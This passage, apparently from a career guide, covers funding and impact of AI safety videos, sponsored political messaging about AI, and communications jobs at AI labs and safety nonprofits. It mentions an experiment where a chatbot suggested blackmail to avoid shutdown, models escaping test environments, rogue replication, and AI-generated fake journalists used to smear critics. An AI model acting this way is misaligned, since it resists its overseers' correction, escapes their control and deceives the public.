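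AI in Context and AI Species did well whichever way Dickens combined views and minutes, and Rational Animations did badly, mainly because it had spent more than all the other channels put together. These broad results are probably more reliable than any single score. The difference between scores of 150 and 300 is not a good reason to choose one channel's job offer over another's.

### Whether watching leads to anything

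A viewer-minute is only worth paying for if it changes what somebody thinks or does. Abramovitch agreed that he really wanted career changes, protests and letters to governments, but he measured viewer-minutes because he could count them.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposed instead counting the actions viewers take. Its best example is a Siliconversations video from May 2025 that showed viewers how to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understood it, led to far fewer emails. At the Siliconversations rate, it would have led to about 35,000.

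The difference probably comes from what the two videos asked for. The whole Siliconversations video was about sending the email. A creator who wants viewers to do something should apparently build the video around that request instead of leaving a link in the description.

But emails are easy to count and take little effort to send. Trazzi admitted that ranking channels by emails could be short-sighted, because a video might start someone on a career change that takes years. He also thought it made more sense to compare each channel with others of the same kind, because podcasts, short clips and technical explainers serve different purposes.

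Surveys can measure whether material changes people's minds. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works with traditional media, reported that about 22% of the people it surveyed came to see AI as an existential risk after reading or watching its material, and still held that view later. The result is striking, but people who agree to take a survey probably pay more attention than casual viewers do.

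The first video in 80,000 Hours' AI in Context series told the story of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances very quickly. The second covered xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Including staff time, the first cost $0.11 per hour watched and the second $0.39. 80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of watching is worth 1/300 to 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it hopes to reach, and they probably pay less attention, but most of them would never have found the website.

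On that range, the equivalent of an hour's reading costs between $0.33 and $33 for the first video and between about $1.20 and $117 for the second. 80,000 Hours thinks the videos look like good value compared with its other programmes, even at the pessimistic end. But an estimate with a hundredfold range is weak evidence, and the team says it lacks good data on who is watching or whether they do anything differently afterwards.

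### Training programmes for creators

In 2025 Mox proposed a paid, full-time fellowship that would bring 20 AI safety video creators to San Francisco for three months. It based its case on an estimate that each dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing.

Akshyae Singh, who had turned down a consulting job to work on AI safety, then started a smaller programme, the Frame Fellowship, with Chen. It took 11 people from more than 150 applicants and ran for eight weeks from January to March 2026. *The Frame Fellowship* promised them flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources. Miles and the makers of AI in Context and AI Species were among the mentors.

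Singh reports that the fellows published more than 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 per piece. About 60% of the fellows (six or seven people) then received funding or contracts. Mateus De Sousa got a job in content strategy at Seismic, and the Future of Life Institute agreed to fund his own work for a year. Hylak won a contract with the Center for AI Safety. Trazzi, another fellow, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and was planning a larger one.

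These results are good for eight weeks, but the founder who reported them was recruiting fellows and raising money for a second round. Some of the fellows were already established. Trazzi, for example, had been interviewing researchers for years and might have found funding anyway. Most of those who paid fellows afterwards were AI safety organisations. Contract work can still provide a living, but the programme seems to have been better at introducing creators to donors and clients than at helping them live on income from their audiences.

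Fellows said that eight weeks was too short. The second round lasted ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, and took 14 people from hundreds of applicants. According to *Meet the Fellows* (2026), they included a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist who had worked for *The New York Times*, and a software engineer who was leaving Oracle to make technical explainers. Six of the 14 planned to work with an organisation during the programme, such as the Midas Project or the Center for AI Safety. Working with an organisation may lead to jobs more reliably than starting a channel alone, though it makes the work more like an ordinary communications job. It is too early to know how many of the fellows will earn a living from what they make.

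Singh hopes to have trained more than 120 creators within a year. The few salaried teams could not hire that many, and most sponsors want an audience that new creators don't have yet. Unless grants grow as quickly as the number of creators, many of them will be competing for the same limited funding.

### Who fails, and why

Nobody seems to have counted the abandoned AI safety channels. Abramovitch's list covers channels that lasted long enough for someone to name them, so its scores are higher than a newcomer can expect.

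Most beginners probably fail because too few people watch. They have to write a gripping script, find a good editor and learn what makes YouTube recommend a video, all before they have any income. *Scaling public understanding of AI alignment and existential risk*, a Manifund funding application from an existing channel that wanted to cover AI safety, warns that YouTube might not promote long educational videos on a niche subject, and that animators who can explain complicated ideas might be hard to find. It counts fewer than 50,000 views per video as failure. At $4 to $7 per 1,000 views, a video with 50,000 views would earn $200 to $350, so publishing one every week would bring in less than $20,000 a year.

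Other creators find an audience but can't make money from it. People who make only short clips are particularly at risk of this. The creator who reported the advertising rates avoided short clips partly because short-form creators have little power to get viewers to buy a product, let alone join a protest.

Expensive channels can close if a single donor changes plans. A team of animators, for example, can make videos that no individual could, but it needs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

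Success is also hard to repeat. The makers of AI in Context expected their first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but it got millions. The second took about as much staff time and cost slightly more, but got less than a third as many views. The team isn't sure why. They also had help that few newcomers could match, including a professional film crew and a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people.

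Some channels with small audiences may still be worth continuing. Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates* came last in all of Dickens's rankings. Shapira replied that most of its value lies in the chance that it will keep growing and become influential, and that any young project looks bad beside a more established one. A donor with many grants can take that chance, because one big success could make up for many failures. The risk is greater for someone with one channel and six months of savings.

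The work can also be isolating. The creator of Siliconversations called YouTube "a very lonely career", especially at the beginning, and thought a programme like Frame would reduce burnout. Frame's first fellows seem to have felt the same way, because they chose to share a house for all eight weeks.

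## Sponsored messages about AI, from safety groups and from industry

Most AI channels earn too little from advertising to support their creators, so a creator may need a sponsor's fee to keep going. Most sponsors are selling a product, but in 2026 groups on both sides of the argument over AI also paid creators to promote opinions, such as that superintelligent AI could kill everyone or that the United States must stay ahead of China.

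### How a sponsorship works

Campaign groups employ partnerships staff to find creators and agree terms for these deals, and many hire an agency to do some or all of that work. A typical deal has six steps.

1. The group or its agency picks creators whose audience it wants to reach, and writes to them with an offer.
2. It sends a brief, which may be a page of facts, a list of suggested lines or a complete script.
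3. The two sides agree a fee. Some sponsors pay a fixed sum per video, and others pay for each click or sign-up.
4. The creator writes a script or films a draft, and the sponsor reviews it. A cautious sponsor may only correct errors, while a controlling one may rewrite the argument.
5. The creator marks the video as paid. YouTube adds a label when a creator declares a paid promotion, but the label doesn't name the sponsor.
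6. The creator publishes on an agreed date, the partnerships staff count views and clicks, and the sponsor or agency pays.

Creators and sponsors can disagree about a video's title at the review, because creators know which words attract viewers and sponsors have to defend those words. Drew Spartz of AI Species told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views. A campaign group that needs legislators to trust it might have refused that change.

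### What safety groups paid for

The Washington Post investigated the safety groups' work with creators in an April 2026 article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. ControlAI's 2025 and 2026 videos on its own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total. A video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science series *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

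The investigation reported no fees for individual videos. One creator said ordinary sponsorships pay $30,000 to $70,000 per million views. At that rate, sponsoring an episode as popular as the *SciShow* one would cost $54,000 to $126,000. ControlAI may have paid more or less, since sponsors agree on a price before anyone knows how many people will watch.

Hank Green, the author and YouTuber behind *SciShow*, took a campaign group's money without sharing its view. He told the Post that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the opposing arguments seriously and wanted viewers to hear several of them. He had also interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel without a sponsor. *SciShow* viewers who trust his judgement might reasonably have wanted to know that he thought the sponsor was probably wrong.

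Other safety money comes as grants, which usually leave creators more freedom. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through its digital media programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship required its first fellows to devote 60% of their output during the eight-week fellowship to AI's impact on society, but the rule did not specify what they should conclude. One fellow, Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mostly covers AI in relation to work and jobs.

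Safety groups have a practical reason to allow this. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. A video about job losses will interest more people, though it may do little to persuade them that AI could escape human control.

The institute also runs a more conventional advertising campaign, Protect What's Human. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site whose title roughly means "Who is making us anxious about AI", reports that the institute spent $8 million in key states on advertisements, including one in which a mother describes her child's suicide. The campaign's public relations agency, People First, recruits builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans as creators. According to Huxiu, campaigns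 that hire such people pay them per post, 10 to 15 working days later. The article is hostile to both camps and accuses them of paying ordinary people to make a planned message look spontaneous. However, a parent who has lost a child may sincerely believe the whole message, and the campaign's spending doesn't make their testimony false.

### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

On 5 September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who runs a popular science channel, published a video about an offer of money to warn viewers that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, a lobbying firm that wouldn't identify its funder offered her a high fee. The firm had already written the script, chosen the papers she would cite and decided how frightened she should look, and it left little room for changes. She refused. She also said that people were paying for optimistic messages about AI and that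 creators disclose very few of these deals.

4gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn’t ”Viewers Like You* (2026), a post on a physics blog, gives a milder account, in which the approach came from effective altruists who give YouTubers grants for educational videos about AI risk. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because educational grants seldom come with instructions about facial expressions. Neither names the funding organisation, and Huxiu says the offer left no financial trail. The case is good evidence that somebody made a heavy-handed offer, but it can't show that any particular safety group works this way.

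4gravitons mainly argues that the offer would have been normal for a different creator. Governments and foundations have long paid for children's television because they want children to learn something, and few people object. 4gravitons calls the presenters of such programmes truth-tellers, and contrasts them with truth-seekers such as journalists, whom people follow for their independent judgement. Hossenfelder's viewers come for her own judgement of other people's claims, and many pay her directly for it, so a sponsor who supplies the verdict is asking her to sell that independence.

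That distinction is useful, but it excuses less than it seems to. The blog says people don't worry much about bias in educational programmes because the material is settled. The probability that AI will cause human extinction isn't settled in the way the alphabet is. A paid video could safely explain how a chatbot learns or what an experiment found, but a presenter who tells viewers how likely AI is to kill them is making a judgement, even on a channel that normally teaches.

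### Build American AI's campaign

The best-documented industry campaign came to light because its agency approached a reporter. SM4, an influencer marketing agency working for Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, sent an invitation to Taylor Lorenz, who covers influencers and politics. Lorenz confirmed the details with several other creators and published them in WIRED. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a Tech Oversight Project press release attacking the campaign, reprinted much of the article.

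Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. At the rates creators reported, a TikTok video would need at least 7 million views to earn that much from advertising, so the offer would tempt many people with mid-sized audiences. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". In the sample lines, the speaker says that China might obtain personal data "from me and my kids" and ends by declaring support for "Team USA".

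The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. According to a briefing document, its organisers now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. People used to hearing Republicans and investors praise the AI industry may listen more closely to a mother who says AI helps her stay organised.

Lorenz described two such posts, one by a creator with 412,000 Instagram followers. Both creators labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser. Tech Oversight called these "undisclosed influencer ads", which is only partly right. Followers could tell that the posts were paid for, but not that a political group had paid or what it wanted from the government.

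Build American AI's supporters could defend its message. Many Democrats and Republicans sincerely believe that Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous, and advocates of regulation also pay for publicity. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a group that is confident in its argument loses little by putting its name on it.

Even the creators might struggle to find out whose money they are taking. OpenAI told WIRED that it had given Build American AI no funding or other support. The newsletter Obsolete reported that the group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, then called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, and that OpenAI denied it again. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says his gifts to Leading the Future are personal.

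Hiring contractors also makes it harder to know who is responsible for what. The Midas Project reported that another Build American AI contractor was using AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without the group's knowledge and that the group had ended the contract.

### More than 80 influencers and one tracking address

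In November 2026 Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication, described a larger operation on X. Its article *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to share mostly pro-industry articles. It traced at least two dozen AI campaigns to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company.

Model Republic followed the shortened links in these posts, which usually passed through an address called mycreator.studio before opening the article. That address carried a code for the creator and the campaign, which would let somebody count each creator's clicks. Many of the links also ended in a tag that named Urban Legend as the source of the traffic. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts that used the address, most of them not about AI.

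According to an old copy of Urban Legend's website code, creators received fees for "conversions", meaning actions such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. A creator paid by the click earns more by making followers angry or curious enough to open the article, while SM4's fixed fee is the same however alarming the video is.

The messages didn't all favour the same companies. The most common themes were attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and support for the Trump administration's policy on chips and China, including Nvidia's sales there. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them. Some of the articles may have been advertisements too, since four of the five from the site Trending Politics carried a "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus" tag.

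There is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked these links. The evidence about payment is weaker because it depends partly on terms from 2023, though one influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links also advertised paid work with the company. The links also don't identify Urban Legend's clients, so a post in favour of Nvidia's exports could come from Nvidia, a political group or an investor. Urban Legend declined to comment.

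The Midas Project campaigns against many of the people it investigates, so it has a motive to look harder at industry money than at its allies' money. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, partly concedes this, writing in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread messages about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group "deserves skepticism". Model Republic published the data behind its analysis, so critics can check the links. Someone could use the same method to look for hidden payments from safety groups.

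### What US law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, expects people who are paid to endorse a product to disclose it. Its Endorsement Guides call for a disclosure that is hard to miss and easy to understand. A creator who endorses a product aloud in a video shouldn't disclose the payment only in the text below it. The guides are not binding law, so the FTC would have to show that a post was deceptive. It can pursue the creator and the ad agency as well as the advertiser.

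Messages about public policy mostly fall outside this system because the FTC regulates commerce, it has little power over genuine nonprofits, and US courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. The boundary is unclear in places, since the guides define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry. A paid post praising American AI companies might therefore count as an endorsement, but one urging Congress to ban superintelligence or to worry about China almost certainly would not.

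Election law leaves the same gap. Federal disclaimer rules for online advertising mainly cover political committees and messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate. Neither SM4's sample lines nor ControlAI's warnings about extinction urge a vote. California and Texas have rules on paid posts, but those apply to elections and ballot measures. A group like Build American AI can also keep its donors' names private, so viewers may not learn where the money came from even when a post names the group. Campaign Legal Center uses the term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without naming their donors.

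### Whether disclosure reduces trust

Many people don't notice disclosures. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a sponsored article on a news page, varying the wording and position of the label. Only 17 (7%) recognised the article as advertising. In a second experiment, which tracked readers' eyes, about 40% looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 60% when it was at the bottom and 90% when it was in the middle of the text.

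People who did recognise the advertising generally thought less of what they had read. The size of that effect is uncertain because the first experiment included so few of them, but a later meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) also found that disclosing sponsorship tends to lower people's opinion of the brand and the source. Most of this research concerns products. Viewers might react differently to a charity that says it wants to prevent a disaster, or more strongly to a political group they already dislike.

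Naming the donors behind a message may matter more than labeling it an ad. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky tested ads in which an outside group attacked a political candidate. People who also learned who had funded the group supported the candidate more than those who didn't, which suggests that they discounted the message. A sponsor that cares only about persuasion therefore has a reason to prefer a vague label.

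### What a creator risks

A creator who names the sponsor will probably lose some viewers' trust and may attract lasting suspicion. *SciShow* credited ControlAI, and critics still treated the episode as propaganda. A video shared on a discussion forum accused *SciShow* and other science channels of fearmongering about AI, and its maker had tried to find out who was paying *SciShow* and Kurzgesagt. A creator who has disclosed the sponsor can at least respond as Green did, by explaining the deal and pointing to unpaid work that takes a different view.

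A creator who hides the sponsor avoids that drawback only until someone finds out. The agency may approach a journalist, as SM4 did, or another creator may publish the offer, as Hossenfelder did. Links can also preserve a record of the sponsorship for years. Followers who learn of one hidden payment have reason to doubt the creator's unpaid opinions too, and later sponsors may not want to be associated with the creator. $5,000 is too little to justify that risk for someone who hopes to live on an audience's support for a decade.

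Creators can reduce the danger by asking for a contract that names the organisation ultimately paying, allows them to name it in the video, and gives them the final say over the script. If an agency refuses to name its client, the creator cannot make an honest disclosure, because they can tell viewers only that somebody paid.

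## Communications and science-writing jobs at safety organisations and AI companies

Readers of a company's blog know who paid for it, so its writers don't have the disclosure problem that sponsored creators do. The blog writers' main constraint is that they speak for their employer. A writer who finds a new model's test results worrying may argue for a blunter sentence, but other people usually decide whether to publish it.

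### What the work involves

Media relations staff decide which reporters to talk to and prepare colleagues for interviews. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Sharon Yang, who leads media relations at the foundation, describes a day when a reporter asked to interview its chief executive about AI grants. Yang skimmed the reporter's recent articles, recommended to her manager that the foundation engage, and later phoned the reporter to learn her angle and deadline. She was also preparing the chief executive for an on-camera interview by guessing the questions, drafting messages, and commenting on his arguments and body language. Her team advises grantmakers on the risks of potential grants, so a group's public reputation may affect its chances of funding.

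At AI companies, much of the work starts with a research paper. OpenAI's *Research Communications Manager, Safety* describes a job that involves identifying the main finding with the researchers, planning the launch, and turning the paper into blog posts, explainers and briefings for journalists. Anthropic's *Communications Manager, Research* (2026) describes a similar job that also involves finding conferences and interviews for research executives.

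Turning a paper into a post means choosing which details to keep. In a typical case, METR, a nonprofit that tests how dangerous AI models are, estimated in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes. The true figure could have been anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. A post that gives only the 162-minute estimate makes the measurement sound far more exact than it was, though few readers will remember the range.

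Writers face the same choice with system cards, which companies publish about a new model's tests and risks. A card can be more than a hundred pages long, so most people read only a summary, and whoever writes the summary decides which results go near the top. Google DeepMind's *Society, Safety & Responsibility* calls for a writer who can explain benchmark scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

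When a model escapes its test environment, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, reporters want an answer within hours, but engineers may need weeks to find out what went wrong. Communications staff have to get lawyers to approve a short statement that includes only what the engineers know. Google DeepMind's *Senior Manager, Society, Safety & Responsibility Communications* role includes this kind of crisis work, along with preparing executives for interviews and government testimony.

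### How METR's findings on GPT-5 reached the public

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and later summarised its conclusion in one careful sentence. It judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5-Thinking was unlikely to pose risks through automating AI research or through "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and runs outside anyone's control.

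OpenAI reviewed the full report before METR could publish it. Lucas Sato of METR said METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He said the cuts did not affect the report's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document not meant as formal oversight. The reasoning extracts were probably the biggest loss, because other researchers could have used them to check METR's interpretation of the model's behaviour.

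OpenAI then described METR's work in the GPT-5 system card. GPT-5 was a family of models, and a reader complained that METR's report didn't specify which one METR had tested. Sato agreed, and pointed out that OpenAI's card more clearly identified the model as gpt-5-thinking.

The next step, TLDR AI's *OpenAI GPT-5, Cursor CLI, Grok ads* (2025), lost much more. This issue of a daily newsletter listed the report as a 44-minute read and summarised it in three sentences. It ended by reporting that GPT-5 lacked the capabilities to pose catastrophic risk "by a large margin", leaving out the two specific dangers, which version was tested, and OpenAI's review. A reader could easily conclude that METR had also ruled out help with biological weapons, which it had not tested for.

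In fairness to the newsletter, METR's later sentence covers future models as well as GPT-5, so it was bound to be more cautious. The newsletter also got the main point right, that METR did not think GPT-5 was catastrophically dangerous. But a communications manager at METR could have improved the short version by writing three sentences for newsletters to copy, including one on the test's limits.

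### Research nonprofits

At small research groups, the scientists often do much of the writing. When METR advertised for someone to run its evaluations, it listed the ability to contribute to its published reports as a bonus. A researcher who writes well may therefore find more openings in technical roles than in communications. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies.

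Epoch AI has separated the two kinds of work more clearly. Its *Communications Specialist* job is one of the few in this field for people near the start of their careers. The specialist schedules social media posts, arranges interviews, produces the newsletter and runs advertising campaigns already approved by the leadership. The *Writer & Editor* job is a founding position on a new media team that aims to publish at least one article a week for a general audience. Epoch had earlier renamed its "Communications Lead" post to stress knowledge of AI and hands-on writing, as it explained in its *Lead Editor* listing.

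Other groups are only starting to build communications teams. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job at Apollo Research for someone to set up its communications from scratch, including a system for handling crises. Such a job offers a lot of freedom but no experienced colleague to catch mistakes. FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit, had more than 30 staff when it advertised, in *Senior Communications Manager*, for one person to both plan and run its communications.

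### MIRI's turn to communications

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, used to focus on technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher* dates the institute's shift towards communications and AI governance to the summer of 2023. MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they instead tried to persuade the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI.

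In 2025, MIRI's communications staff worked mainly on launching Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For 2026, MIRI listed seven overlapping roles. A core communications manager would answer press emails and produce the newsletter. An outreach director would persuade podcasters and YouTubers to cover MIRI's ideas, and could pay some of them. Staff writers would turn technical reports and proposed laws into one-page summaries.

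*MIRI Comms is hiring* set a target of hiring two to eight people within three months and described an imagined team meeting. In it, one person reports that the team has tried half a dozen metaphors for something the public often misunderstands and found the one that works best. Another, a writer, has cut a governance document by a third and made it clearer.

MIRI wanted this testing because it had relied largely on "vibes and intuition". It called the book a success and had gained many new media contacts, but it was still looking for an analyst to work out what was effective. Testing could favour a metaphor that people like over one that is more accurate. MIRI seems to have expected this risk, because the analyst would also look for meaning that gets lost.

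MIRI's writers have as little freedom to disagree in public as an AI company's writers do. Someone who thinks the book exaggerates the danger would be as unhappy at MIRI as a company's writer would be promoting one of its models that they think is unsafe.

### Pay, experience and who approves the text

The table compares these jobs with others at Coefficient Giving and Anthropic, including Coefficient Giving's *Comms Officer (AI)* and Anthropic's *Member of Editorial Staff*. All are from 2026 job advertisements.

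| Employer | Job | Annual pay | Background | Who directs or approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Seven communications roles | $80,000 to $160,000 for most | No fixed requirement, but a paid trial task | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | Communications specialist | $95,000 to $140,000 | 2 years' work, some of it in communications or media | Lead editor and leadership |
| Epoch AI | Writer and editor | $150,000 to $180,000 | 5 years editing at a major publication | The job includes setting editorial standards |
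| Coefficient Giving | Communications officer (AI) | $163,694, including a retirement contribution | 3 to 7 years' work | Likely manager is the head of communications |
| Google DeepMind | Safety writer | $134,000 to $196,000, plus bonus and shares | 5 years in policy communications, technical writing or journalism | The writer manages approvals |
| OpenAI | Safety research communications manager | $185,000 to $205,000, plus shares | 7 years in science, technology or safety communications | Work with research, policy, safety and legal teams |
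| Anthropic | Research communications manager | $255,000 | 8 years in communications | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Member of editorial staff | $295,000 to $345,000 | A body of published or edited work | Editorial team guards the house style |

MIRI would pay much more for a star. It invited any "national media figure" worth $500,000 a year to get in touch.

Pay at the companies varies by job as well as by employer. OpenAI offered $297,000 to $330,000 for a communications manager covering how it makes money. The bottom of that range is 45% above the top of the range for safety research. Safety work at OpenAI doesn't always pay less, though, as its *Media Relations, Safety Communications* job offered $275,000 to $330,000.

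Employers say much less about how work is approved for publication than about pay. Anthropic's *Standards Editor* job pays $265,000 to $295,000 and includes responsibility for the process of getting work published. OpenAI wants research launches to match its "safety, policy, and communications priorities". Neither company explains who makes the final decision when a researcher and a lawyer disagree about a sentence. Applicants could ask the interviewer to describe a recent disagreement of this kind and how it ended.

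Companies can also have a say over what outsiders write. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because METR had received sensitive information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, and METR says the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. METR could refuse a company's edits, but the company might then share less with it next time.

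### People who left over what they could publish

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites WIRED's report that he had become frustrated with limits on publishing. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

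Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on AI's economic harms and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope. In a memo quoted in Briefly's summary of the same article, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the company should still discuss hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes" by building solutions.

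Kwon's argument makes sense as a reason for OpenAI to work on solutions. It is a weaker reason to withhold a finding, because workers and governments could prepare for job losses even if OpenAI had no remedy.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AI that matches human abilities, had left a year earlier. In his farewell post, he accepted that companies need some limits on publishing and said he had helped write OpenAI's, but he said those limits had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team, which had included the company's economic researchers.

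Cunningham and Brundage were both researchers. No communications employee at these companies seems to have published a similar account. Communications staff may have fewer complaints, since they agreed from the start to argue the company's case. They also have more to lose by complaining, because their next employer will want someone discreet.

### Whether company writers help the public

The case for these jobs starts with how much AI companies know that outsiders don't. Their staff see the results of internal tests months before anyone else, and many researchers struggle to explain their work to non-specialists. In its advertisement for a communications lead at the Anthropic Institute, its research arm for AI's effects on society, Anthropic says it wants to reduce "information asymmetries" between itself and the outside world. Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them. For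 example, the public knows about the chatbot that suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down because Anthropic ran the experiment and published it. A writer who makes such results clear and easy to find helps reporters, legislators and rival companies.

Critics reply that the same writing helps sell the companies' products. Google DeepMind says its safety communications team is "dedicated to cementing trust and confidence" in the company as the leader in developing advanced AI safely. Such a team will find it hard to publish evidence that the trust is undeserved. OpenAI's *Product Marketing Manager, Research & Safety* combines explaining safety research with reaching developers and business customers. Anthropic's *Executive Communications Writer* would promote both the company's "market-leading commercial posture" and its commitment to public benefit. Even the Anthropic Institute job includes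 building a personal brand for its head, Jack Clark.

On this view, even a frank admission can be good marketing, because it makes the company look honest. The signers of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic accused it of using its reputation for safety in much this way. Another worry is that a company writer's pay may depend partly on the share price, whereas Transformer bars its reporters from owning shares in the companies they cover.

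In its job advertisement, OpenAI asks for someone who can explain research without "overstating impact, or creating unnecessary alarm". This is reasonable as a general rule, but the company decides how much alarm is necessary, and it loses more from too much than from too little.

The two sides disagree mainly about what the companies hold back. Each embarrassing result a company publishes is evidence of its honesty, but outsiders cannot know how many it withholds. A company could provide better evidence by announcing a test before running it and promising to publish the result whatever it was. It could also let evaluators such as METR publish without its approval, while keeping the right to remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

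An applicant to an AI company may reason that if they refuse the job, someone less careful will take it. This argument could well hold for a senior editor who can stop a misleading post. It is much less convincing for a junior writer, who has little power over the text, because the company could easily find someone else just as careful.

### Moving from journalism into these jobs

Naina Bajekal spent a decade in journalism, including six years in senior posts at *Time*, before joining Coefficient Giving in July 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Naina Bajekal*. Roush (2024) reported in *Executive editor Bajekal departing Time magazine* that she had been overseeing the magazine's world and technology coverage and editing its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Elbert Ventura made a similar move in April 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Elbert Ventura*. He had been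 executive editor of Vox and the founding editor of Future Perfect, its section on the best ways to do good.

Journalism and communications jobs involve much of the same work, such as spotting what is new in a long document, editing experts' prose and meeting deadlines. Coefficient Giving counts covering AI as a journalist as relevant experience for its AI communications job. But for its *Communications Officer (Media Relations)* job, it strongly prefers people who have already spoken on the record for an organisation, which few reporters have done. Former political press officers have an advantage there. Yang was a spokesperson for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Tani reported that the foundation hired more people with political communications experience after a series of critical stories in Politico. Reporters will probably do better applying for writing and editing jobs.

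Pay is one attraction of these jobs. Anthropic's lowest salary for a member of its editorial staff is $105,000 more than the highest salary *The New York Times* offered a reporter to cover Anthropic and OpenAI.

That gap creates a problem even before anyone changes jobs, because a reporter who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and readers won't know. There is no sign that this affected Bajekal's editing, but her case shows how closely the two fields are connected. *Time* took its first Tarbell fellows while she was a senior editor there, and in 2025 she answered Semafor's questions about the fellowship on behalf of its biggest funder. Journalists who apply to an organisation they cover should tell their editor and stop covering it immediately. Those who want to return to reporting should expect an editor to keep them off stories about their old employer,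 which could rule out a large part of the AI beat.

### AI writing tools and junior jobs

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI has reduced the number of entry-level communications jobs at these organisations. Job advertisements show only how some of the tasks are changing. Epoch's specialist checks the accuracy of a "largely automated" list of media contacts, which a junior employee might once have built by hand. The specialist still writes first drafts of event descriptions and speaker biographies, even though Epoch's staff can spend as much as they like on AI tools with a manager's approval. Anthropic's standards editor helps develop ways to publish faster using its chatbot, Claude, and Google DeepMind counts fluency with AI tools as a plus.

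Most of the jobs with a stated minimum require at least three years' experience, and several require seven or eight. Small teams often prefer people who need little training, and the companies' jobs involve talking to reporters about sensitive subjects, so AI may not be the reason. Comparing these advertisements with the same employers' from 2022 would be a better test of whether AI has raised the requirements, although several of the teams were tiny or did not exist then.

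Coefficient warns that it may screen applications for signs that a candidate used an AI model to write them. A beginner could instead write a plain summary of a recent safety paper and submit it with a note on what they left out and why, since deciding what to leave out is a large part of the job.

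## How public advocacy affects a later career in policy or research

People who speak publicly about AI risk leave a record that later employers can search. Reputational spillover occurs when one job or public stance affects how later employers, colleagues or officials judge a person. It can help or hurt. For example, a resignation letter that angers one AI company may impress its rival.

### Five ways a public stance can follow someone

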